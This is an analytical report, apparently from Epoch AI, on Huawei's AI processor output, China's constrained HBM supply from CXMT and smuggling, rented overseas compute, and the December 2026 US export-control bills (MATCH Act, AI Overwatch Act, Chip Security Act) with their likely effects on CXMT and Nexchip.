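| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 2026 figure per gigabyte is easy to check. An average Nvidia chip that year counts as 3.9 H100s. If it has 288 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's B300 does, it provides 0.0135 H100s per gigabyte. A 950DT provides half an H100 with 96 gigabytes, or 0.0053 per gigabyte, so the Nvidia chip provides about 2.6 times as much computing power per gigabyte.

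Huawei's memory shortage should ease considerably by 2028. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about who buys the memory, about 9% of the world's HBM wafers would supply Huawei and 44% would supply Nvidia, roughly five times as many. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the leading manufacturers' better yields and the delay between starting a wafer and finishing a processor.

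The ninefold advantage per gigabyte in 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Early reports said it would have a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia kept the full terabyte, the same supply of HBM would go into about a quarter as many chips, and the total gap would be closer to 25 times than 100. The chips would have less peak computing power in total, but each would have more memory for large models.

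More memory would not let Huawei match Nvidia's output this decade. In one deliberately implausible case, Huawei spends over $40 billion in 2028 to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers. Its output would reach 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of Nvidia's. In another, Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

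### Why earlier forecasts differ

Patel and colleagues (2025) and Grunewald and Akula (February 2026) also estimated how many processors Chinese HBM could support in 2026. In the last row of this table, each 910C counts as 0.79 H100s and each 950DT as half an H100.

| | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald and Akula | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 2 million from CXMT | 7 million from all Chinese makers | 960,000 in finished Huawei processors |
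| Stacks per processor | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Packaging losses | None deducted | 30% | Already deducted |
| Processors | 250,000–300,000 | about 600,000 | 240,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 200,000–240,000 | about 470,000 | about 120,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of processors is similar to that of Patel and colleagues largely by coincidence. Epoch AI estimates about half as many stacks but assumes each processor uses half as many. It also assumes larger stacks, with 24 gigabytes each instead of the 16 typical of a 910C.

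Grunewald and Akula's higher figure probably reflects a much better yield. To make seven million 16-gigabyte stacks (112 million gigabytes) at a 25% yield, Chinese makers would need about 54,000 HBM wafers a month throughout 2026, nearly as many as Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to run at the end of 2027. At a 70% yield, about what SK Hynix achieves, they would need 19,000. If CXMT went steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it would average 17,500. The forecast therefore fits CXMT's expansion only if the company's HBM yield is close to SK Hynix's.

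The same calculation matches Patel and colleagues' figure of 2 million stacks at a 25% yield, but only if memory reaches finished processors without delay. The five-month lag that Epoch AI uses is more realistic for a company whose production is growing this fast.

### What could make the estimate wrong

CXMT was only preparing for limited production of HBM3E in the autumn, so the estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM could be too high. The headline figure would still hold if Huawei made none of them, with Huawei's total falling to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

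The amount of smuggled HBM is harder to estimate. Epoch AI looks for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and assumes that the extra money came from HBM at $15 a gigabyte. If smugglers charged $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Smuggled HBM accounts for about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 2026 estimate. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that the route through these distributors had closed, but Wang and colleagues still thought in June 2026 that HBM3 was reaching China through other countries, sometimes inside partly assembled modules from which buyers remove it.

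The largest number in the model, 750,000 950PRs, is Huawei's reported plan. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* repeated it in November, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* put Huawei's expected total for the year at 1.6 million chips, close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million. An older report, IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), also gives 1.6 million, but for dies, which would make only 800,000 processors at two dies each.

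Huawei is also only part of the Chinese industry. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and Baidu should supply about 1 million chips in 2026 and Cambricon 300,000, and total supply could reach 3.5 million, including about 1 million made abroad. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese-designed computing power, which would put the total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the other companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the total would be about 1.9 million. Either way, Chinese designers would produce less than a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia.

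H100-equivalents also measure peak speed, which few programs reach. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real gap in arithmetic is probably larger. The 910C's score is especially generous because many newer models use 8-bit numbers. Comparing the 910C with the H100's 8-bit speed would halve its score and cut Huawei's total to about 710,000 H100-equivalents. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek partly avoids this problem by converting its models to a different 8-bit format that the 910C can handle.

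The estimate undervalues Huawei's chips for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same bandwidth per dollar.

### What ordinary memory can do

Slow memory hampers a processor much less during prefill, when it reads the whole prompt at once, than during decode, when it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

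If a model stores each weight in 4 bits, a byte holds two weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes four operations per byte for each token. With 2,000 tokens in the prompt, the processor can do 8,000 operations for every byte of weights it fetches.

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT processors have the same arithmetic units, which can perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so the processor must perform 1,250 operations per byte to keep those units fully busy. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 trillion bytes a second, which lowers the requirement to 500. The 2,000-token prompt requires more operations per byte than either threshold, so both processors process it at about the same speed.

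If the model is writing answers for 100 people at once, it produces one token for each of them at every step, so each byte fetched from memory provides only 400 operations. The 950PR can then use about 32% of its arithmetic speed and the 950DT 80%, so the 950DT writes two and a half times as fast. In practice both chips do worse, because they also have to fetch a separate record of each conversation.

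A company can therefore use 950PRs for prefill and save its scarce HBM processors for decode. Patel and colleagues list this among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to the controls. But a company with many 950PRs and few 950DTs could process prompts much faster than it could generate answers, so ordinary memory reduces the need for HBM without eliminating it.

Chinese companies use some Nvidia chips in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that they bought over a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026. These cards use GDDR, a kind of DRAM for graphics cards, and are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, has almost the same speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR.

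Training needs more bandwidth and requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning, a common part of training, also spends much of its time on decode, because the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. Patel and colleagues therefore consider LPDDR and GDDR unsuitable for training leading models or running them on a large scale.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. A successful V5 would show that Chinese-designed processors can train a leading model, though some of those processors may contain Korean memory.

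### Chips from abroad

Imported chips have provided much of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million by estimating how much Chinese companies need. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add between 31% and 44% to these totals.

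Licensed imports could have added about as much. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. The rule covered Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. The US government approved sales of 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million companies had requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

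Far fewer H200s reached Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic processors. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The H200s in Hong Kong alone have about five times the computing power of all the processors Huawei might build with Chinese HBM in 2026.

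Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan and that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have five- to seven-year contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent is also leasing 100,000 processors there from Oracle. If each has the computing power of a little over two H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips generally do, that lease alone provides more computing power than all of Huawei's 950DTs.

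*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the total is uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

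### The November rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, the US government generally treated renting computing power as a service outside its export rules, since no chip or software went to the customer. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed.

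The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so its total processing performance is about 15,800, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would total more than 40 times the limit.

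Companies already providing more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also applies when someone else trains a model and supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

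Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese laboratories' remote access, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Some laboratories are looking for capacity in Europe and the United States through local companies with no obvious links to China. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it the power to restrict remote access, which suggests that officials doubted they already had it. Eastland reports that the bills congressional leaders have added to the defence package include similar limits.

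Prices and service limits already point to a severe shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s costing about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read so that it could use more processors for training. Chinese companies want well over 5 million AI chips in 2026, far more than domestic designers can supply. Losing rented capacity would therefore make each Huawei processor more valuable, but it would not enable Huawei to make more.

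### What dearer memory does elsewhere

American AI companies can buy HBM legally, but the memory shortage raises their costs too. Grunewald and Akula estimate that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. At that share, a 50% rise in its price would make the chip 25% more expensive to produce.

Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems uses 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which costs about $22,800 at the third quarter's average price. Server memory usually costs more than that average.

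TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If that is right and memory prices halved, what now costs these companies $100 would cost $76.50, and the same budget would buy about 31% more of everything.

Nvidia is responding by using less memory. It is considering smaller capacities for the Rubin Ultra. It is also expected to use stacks of twelve dies instead of sixteen. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because taller stacks need more wafers and waste more of them.

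CXMT can partly relieve the shortage of ordinary memory. If world DRAM supply fell 13% short of demand in 2027, in line with Wang and colleagues' forecast, losing CXMT's expected 12% of all bits would raise the shortfall to about 23%, assuming other manufacturers could not fill the gap. American cloud companies can benefit without buying CXMT's chips, because Chinese buyers who choose CXMT leave more Korean memory for everyone else.

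The benefit would shrink as CXMT made more HBM for Chinese AI processors. If CXMT used a fifth of its wafers for HBM in 2028, the world's supply of ordinary DRAM would fall by about 2% to 3%.

CXMT could even help Nvidia get more HBM. Ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable than HBM, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have less reason to move wafers into HBM. If CXMT supplied more ordinary DRAM, that profit would fall and the three would have more reason to switch. The effect should stay small until about 2028, because all four companies are short of factory space and the three leaders have already committed many of their wafers under long-term contracts.

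## Whether the controls slowed or helped Chinese chipmakers, and the bills of December 2026

CXMT earns record profits and makes almost no usable HBM, so both supporters and critics of export controls can cite it. Supporters say the controls kept Chinese companies behind by denying them the tools and memory they needed. Critics say the controls gave those companies a protected home market, more state money and a reason to build up domestic suppliers. Congress is now close to writing tighter controls into law.

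### Two arguments, step by step

The denial argument goes like this:

1. Chinese companies needed foreign tools or foreign HBM to make advanced chips.
2. The controls kept these out of their hands.
3. Nothing they could buy at home was an adequate substitute.
4. They would therefore be further ahead today if the controls had never existed.

The protection argument starts from the same event:

1. The controls cut Chinese buyers off from foreign suppliers, or made them afraid of being cut off.
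2. Those buyers turned to Chinese suppliers they would otherwise have ignored, and the state spent more than it otherwise would have.
3. The extra sales, money and experience made the Chinese suppliers better.
4. This improvement was worth more than the tools and memory that Chinese companies lost.

The arguments that controls slowed Chinese chipmakers and that controls helped them contradict each other only in their conclusions. A chipmaker can lose a year because it lacks a good etching machine and, in the same year, help a Chinese toolmaker improve its own. The missing tool hurts the chipmaker immediately, while a domestic supplier may take years to become good. Both arguments also compare what happened with what would have happened without controls, which nobody can observe. How well each argument fits varies a great deal from product to product.

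### HBM

The argument that the controls slowed Chinese companies by denying them supplies is strongest for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last month before the ban, Chinese companies obtained about 7 million HBM stacks, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C processors at eight stacks each. That is twice as many 910Cs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. Samsung was clearing unsold stock and might not have kept supplying HBM at that rate without the ban, but even a fraction of that supply would have relieved Huawei's shortage.

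The ban on HBM sales hurts Huawei, but it protects CXMT from foreign competition. If Samsung could still sell HBM in China, few designers would choose CXMT's, which works less well and may cost more. Because Samsung cannot, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E. The controls on tools still hold CXMT back.

So far the protection has brought CXMT willing customers, but the company has very little memory to sell them. Some of the delay in production would have happened without the controls. South Korean companies had a head start, having made HBM2 since 2016, and CXMT loses nearly a third of its stacks in assembly, where the controls on machines are weak.

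### Ordinary DRAM

The controls caused little of CXMT's growth in ordinary DRAM, although it looks like the critics' best example. Hefei financed the company years before October 2022. CXMT then nearly tripled its capacity by 2024 using foreign machines, many of which it could buy legally, so neither the argument that the controls slowed Chinese chipmakers nor the argument that they helped fits those years well. Its 2026 profits came from a worldwide shortage.

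The controls may have helped in smaller ways. CXMT had reason to buy tools early because it feared further rules, and Chinese toolmakers began supplying its production lines. But Beijing did more to protect the home market for server memory when it barred Micron from critical infrastructure in May 2023. If the ban was retaliation for the American controls, then the controls helped CXMT indirectly, though Beijing also had its own reasons to favour a Chinese supplier.

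CXMT's capacity kept rising after January 2025, when American rules covered every process it was running. Wang and colleagues forecast that it would grow by roughly a third in 2026. Any damage from the controls is more likely to appear in yields and costs. CXMT's yields are reportedly below normal for a mature process, and its DDR5 costs about 30% more per bit than the leaders'. Limits on equipment could explain both, but so could inexperience, since CXMT has been selling DRAM for only about seven years. The controls probably made CXMT's memory more expensive to produce without greatly reducing its output.

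### NAND and legacy chips

Comparing YMTC with CXMT is close to an experiment on the effect of being put on the Entity List. The two companies are the same age and both had heavy state backing, but the United States listed only YMTC. YMTC ships 16% of the world's NAND bits, a larger share than CXMT has in DRAM, which suggests that a listing does not cripple a chipmaker.

YMTC's case is weak evidence, however, because the company reportedly kept buying American tools through other companies, so nobody knows what a properly enforced listing would have done. NAND also depends less on fine lithography than DRAM does, and YMTC had its own bonding technology before the listing. The safest conclusion is that a listing with large gaps in enforcement did not stop a capable company. American limits on upgrading Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants may even have weakened two of YMTC's main competitors.

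The evidence from legacy chips does not strongly support either argument. The thresholds in the American controls do not cover these chips, and diverted investment explains little of Nexchip's growth. Some Chinese buyers have probably moved to domestic foundries because they feared losing access to foreign ones, but Nexchip's fastest growth in 2026 came from customers outside mainland China.

### What comparisons between companies can show

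Economists often study a rule by comparing companies it affected with similar ones it did not, before and after it took effect. This method is hard to apply to Chinese memory makers because there are only two large ones, they make different products, and they bought tools ahead of each rule. A researcher who started from a rule's date would count the stockpiled tools as ordinary investment before that date and as surprising growth after it.

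Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for AI software in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers "forked", or copied for their own use, public code repositories related to language models. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository associated with China and by 0.012 per repository associated with the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around controls on advanced computing. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less computing power.

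Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Both findings support the protection argument's claim that people in China change their behaviour when foreign supply looks unsafe. But Jin and colleagues describe only an association, and a popular new Chinese model or a government campaign in the same weeks could also have raised the number of forks. Developers' behaviour is also limited evidence about chipmakers, because a developer can copy a repository in seconds, while a factory may need years to replace an imported machine.

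American suppliers seem to have lost less so far than trade statistics suggest. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion from China in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies presumably supplied many customers from factories in other countries. It is unclear from these figures how many sales the controls prevented and how many stockpiling added.

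ASML's sales to China are also hard to interpret. China provided 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The company expects that share to fall to about 20% this year. Tighter controls could explain the fall, but so could the end of Chinese stockpiling or faster growth elsewhere.

### The listing that Washington held back

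The Commerce Department could have restricted CXMT by name but has so far chosen not to. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that an interagency committee had approved CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the department had never published the decisions. One source said at least 75 of the approved Chinese organisations worked on advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models.

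By June, the bureau run by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters. The pause was never announced as a policy, but Reuters' sources said Kessler had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. The bureau did not comment on CXMT and said only that it uses many tools, including the Entity List.

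China's foreign ministry repeated its general opposition to the list. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the pause, if true, a positive signal for relations. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the department began adding names again on 23 November, but these were Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian companies.

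American suppliers already need licences to equip CXMT's advanced DRAM lines, so listing the company would now mainly extend the licence requirement to ordinary goods and any older lines. It could also make Japanese and Dutch officials more willing to act against CXMT.

CXMT sued in a Washington federal court on 28 August to challenge its place on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) that the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to make a company "military-linked". Shi thinks recent rulings show that American judges are willing to examine the government's evidence. Even if CXMT wins, it would still face the main bill now before Congress, which identifies the company through a different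 law.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act would take much of the decision about CXMT away from the Commerce Department. It would also press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their toolmakers as tightly as the United States restricts its own.

Two versions are public. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the first on 2 April 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Later that month he offered a replacement in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Under the committee version:

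1. Within 90 days of the act becoming law, American officials draw up a list of "chokepoint" tools, meaning those that China cannot make in volume at a quality close to the world leader's. They also list the Chinese factories that need controls.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to refuse exports of those tools to China, with few exceptions, and to require licences for servicing.
3. By day 240, officials either certify that every supplier country has complied or tell Congress which have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
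4. For any country that has not complied, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to its tools, by claiming jurisdiction over them or restricting the American parts inside.

If a country later adopts equivalent controls of its own, Washington may lift the American ones.

| | Bill as introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
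| Immersion DUV machines | All of them, anywhere in China | Defined by control-list codes, leaving out one technical limit |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Included by name | Not named |
| Chipmakers covered as whole companies | CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong | CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, through an earlier law |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no set policy |
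| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The committee version omits the technical limit, apparently to keep the lithography ban as broad as before. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants from the countrywide ban.

The committee version names no chipmaker. It covers any company in the procurement law that will stop federal agencies buying products with CXMT, YMTC or SMIC chips, if American controls already restricted that company on 1 January 2026. It also cites the January 2025 rule that redefined advanced DRAM, probably to include CXMT, which is not on the Entity List and might otherwise have escaped. ChinaTalk also reads the amended bill as covering these three companies. Tom's Hardware reported that all five remained in a draft of 16 April.

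Reports as late as November still gave allies 150 days. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, a 150-day period would end on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day period on 17 August. The longer period would give Chinese companies another three months to stockpile.

In the final negotiations, lawmakers kept the softer rule on servicing. Eastland reports that toolmakers will need American permission to maintain restricted machines but will not face an outright ban. The department that held back CXMT's listing will again decide whether to allow this work.

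A short clause in the committee version could also weaken the act. Under this clause, nothing in the act directs officials to impose unilateral controls where an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. The clause was probably meant to stop American toolmakers from losing sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors, but a reluctant administration might use it as a reason to wait.

### The other two bills

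The AI Overwatch Act covers finished chips. Eastland says it would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of similar power for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a revised November text as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so lawmakers may have changed the period during negotiations. The act would also limit Chinese companies' remote access to such chips abroad, which the Commerce Department's November rule already does in part.

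The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia has since told some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its own software, which can report where processors are.

Neither bill directly restricts Chinese memory makers. But the AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's best processors out of China, which could increase demand for Huawei's processors and therefore for Chinese HBM.

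### Where the defence bill stands

None of the three bills was law on 4 December 2026. They are due to be part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. In July, Senate leaders planned to include them, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence bill that month over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

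House and Senate leaders have since agreed to put the three bills into a combined text. On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune started the procedure for a vote on an empty "shell" bill, to which he may add the defence bill and government funding, which runs out on 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune wanted to release the full text over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, but that the parties were still negotiating, partly over money for the war.

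Both chambers must still pass the final text, and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass. But last year Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill, and Eastland notes that administrations usually lobby for changes at this stage. If the package fails, the bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take over both chambers, and several of their leaders support the measures.

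### The case for tighter tools, and the Dutch objection

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to stop companies from buying tools for older factories and moving them to advanced ones. They would restrict whole companies instead of individual plants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The conservative group American Compass and two allied organisations wrote to House leaders that China was exploiting gaps in the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* says that a congressional committee on China also recommended the act in a report on how the country obtains chipmaking technology.

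YMTC is a counterexample, since it kept growing despite a restriction on the whole company. The act would at least leave intermediaries with fewer countries to buy from. But officials would still have to find out where machines end up, and both parties think the export agency lacks experts, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

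Supporters also like that a law would last, because no president could reverse it alone. ChinaTalk even calls the resulting controls almost immutable. But both public versions expire after five years, so the act would bind the next president for most of a term and then need renewing.

The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November. Its foreign ministry called the provisions that apply outside the United States "unacceptable", and it wants to keep judging licences case by case, with allies cooperating voluntarily. Supporters of the act can reply that voluntary cooperation took 23 months to produce Dutch controls on the less advanced immersion machines and still allows servicing, and that the American controls could end once the Netherlands adopts its own. That is a small concession to sovereignty, because the Dutch would face a ban either way and could choose only whether to write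 it themselves.

### ASML's losses

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%, IO+ reports. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the lost revenue would equal roughly three-quarters of its Chinese business. Servicing alone is unlikely to bring in that much, so the estimate may include lost machine sales. Replacing the ban with a licence requirement should reduce the loss if Washington approves most applications.

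Supporters of the act think it unfair that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still earn money from service work that American toolmakers have had to give up. ASML's dependence on China is falling.

The Dutch government also worries that the act would speed up China's development of its own tools. Chinese companies already have strong reasons to develop them, so the act may add little incentive in etching and deposition. It could add more in lithography, where Chinese factories have still been able to buy some of ASML's machines.

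### Nvidia's protected market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, applies the protection argument to AI processors, saying that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set standards. Others who favour selling to China add that the revenue pays for American research. Nvidia still took in $2.4 billion in China in its quarter to October by selling weaker chips, though it has told investors to expect nothing from the country.

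The shortage of HBM weakens Huang's argument for now. Chinese companies want far more AI chips than domestic designers can supply, so blocking an Nvidia sale does not let Huawei make more processors. It does let Huawei charge more and invest the extra money. Beijing has also kept many approved H200s out of the mainland, so Huawei would have some protection even if Washington allowed every sale. Huang's argument will become stronger around 2028 if CXMT's HBM production grows as forecast.

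Huang is also a less effective advocate than he was a year ago. In November he briefly lost his job over a scandal about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but said the company had obeyed the law.

### Beijing's objection

The Chinese embassy in Washington says the three bills would arbitrarily disrupt global supply chains and accuses the United States of turning trade into a weapon (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has a weak case for objecting in principle, because it has itself restricted Micron's sales and approved H200 imports. But it is partly right about the disruption, since less Chinese memory during a shortage would raise prices for everyone, including American cloud companies.

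Beijing could also retaliate. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and defence companies need, and analysts cited by IO+ warn of Chinese measures against European industry.

### What the act would do to CXMT

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought the original bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make existing machines almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. That forecast seems too strong for the softened version. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's servicing.

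The table uses Wang and colleagues' forecasts to give a rough estimate for CXMT, assuming the act takes full effect in mid-August 2027. The fall in yield in the last row is hypothetical.

| Case | CXMT's capacity at the end of 2028 | Working output compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled and domestic tools allow the planned expansion | 500,000 wafers a month | Unchanged |
| Expansion stops when the act takes effect | About 395,000 | 21% lower |
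| Expansion stops, and poor servicing cuts yield from 80% to 60% | About 395,000 | 41% lower |

The result will most likely fall between the first two rows. The lithography stockpile would help, and the Commerce Department could license enough servicing to keep existing machines running. But CXMT also buys etching and deposition tools from Tokyo Electron, and officials would by default deny licenses for almost any new foreign tool for its factories. CXMT could turn to Chinese toolmakers, but the act would also restrict their supplies, including imported components, which could take longer to replace than the finished machines.

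If CXMT stopped expanding, the four largest DRAM makers would have about 4% fewer wafers at the end of 2028 than Wang and colleagues forecast. The loss in bits would be closer to 3%, because each CXMT wafer holds less memory than average. Buyers would notice that loss during a shortage, but supply would not collapse.

China's HBM output might fall less than its output of ordinary memory. Beijing could still press CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, as Wang and colleagues expect. If CXMT's total capacity were 395,000, it would have 295,000 left for ordinary DRAM instead of 400,000, a cut of 26%. The act would then hurt phone and computer makers more than Huawei. This depends on CXMT having enough of the machines used to make the vertical wires in HBM, and the original bill restricted those machines by name.

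### What it would do to Nexchip and other legacy foundries

Nexchip would lose much less. It makes no advanced chips, and neither public version covers the company as a whole, so suppliers could still sell it most ordinary tools. The 84% of its revenue that comes from processes of 90 nanometres and above would be fairly safe, because those older processes do not need immersion lithography.

Nexchip's new plant for 40- and 28-nanometre chips is more exposed. The lithography ban applies everywhere in China, including at factories that make only display drivers and image sensors. Because Nexchip is Chinese-owned, it would not qualify for the exemption for foreign plants. With full production not expected until 2028, Nexchip would have a strong reason to take delivery of every immersion machine it needs before the summer of 2027. After that, it could still need American approval to have them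 serviced.

SMIC would face much tighter limits on the same kind of chip. The committee version covers all its factories, including the four new ones for legacy chips. If SMIC could not finish equipping them, some of its customers might turn to Nexchip. The original bill would treat Hua Hong like SMIC, but the committee version would treat Hua Hong's legacy factories like Nexchip's.
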